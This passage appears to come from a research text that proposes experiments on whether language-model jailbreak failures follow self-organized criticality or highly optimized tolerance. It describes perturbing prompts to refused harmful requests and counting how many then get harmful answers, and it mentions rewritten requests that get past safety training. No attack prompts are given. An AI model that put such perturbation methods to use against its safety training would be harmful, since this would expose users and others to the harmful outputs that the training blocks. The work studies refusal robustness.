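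Researchers could use existing methods to test for a link between criticality and jailbreak success. Chang and colleagues' 150 small models were trained to refuse on the same examples but differed in how often jailbreaks succeeded. Measuring λ or the branching ratio in each model would show whether jailbreaks succeeded more often on models closer to criticality. A positive result would be the first direct evidence that criticality affects refusal, though it would not show that the models had organized themselves into a critical state.

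Evidence that failures do not depend on what developers anticipated would favour SOC over HOT. In one sense they clearly do depend on it, because safety training makes models fail less often on the kinds of input it covers. Galisai and colleagues, for example, got harmful answers far more often with rewritten requests than with direct ones. The rewriting changed the prompts a great deal, so this is not a fair test of small disturbances, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that anticipation makes no difference. A weaker version of SOC could still be right, in which developers control how often failures start but not how far they spread.

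To test this, researchers could take a model whose safety data they know and collect many small changes to prompts, half of them covered in training and half not. The two groups would disturb the network's first layers equally. The researchers would apply each change to 1,000 harmful requests that the model normally refuses, then measure the size of the failure by counting how many now get harmful answers. They would leave changes that produce no harmful answers out of the comparison of sizes.

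SOC predicts the same distribution of sizes in both groups. If the size exponent were 1.5, changes that unlock at least ten times as many requests would be about three times rarer in each group. SOC also predicts that the exponent will stay the same after further hardening, and that the largest failures will unlock a greater share of requests in larger models if the cascades have room to grow. HOT predicts that the covered changes will rarely unlock more than a few requests, while some of the others will unlock hundreds.

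Similar distributions in the two groups would not establish SOC, because the safety training might have had no effect on the covered changes, or its protection might have extended equally to both groups. To rule out both possibilities, the researchers would first need to confirm that the covered changes unlock requests less often than the others. They would also need to trace how each disturbance spreads through the network and check its branching ratio and exponents, because a mixture of easy and hard requests could produce a power law by itself.
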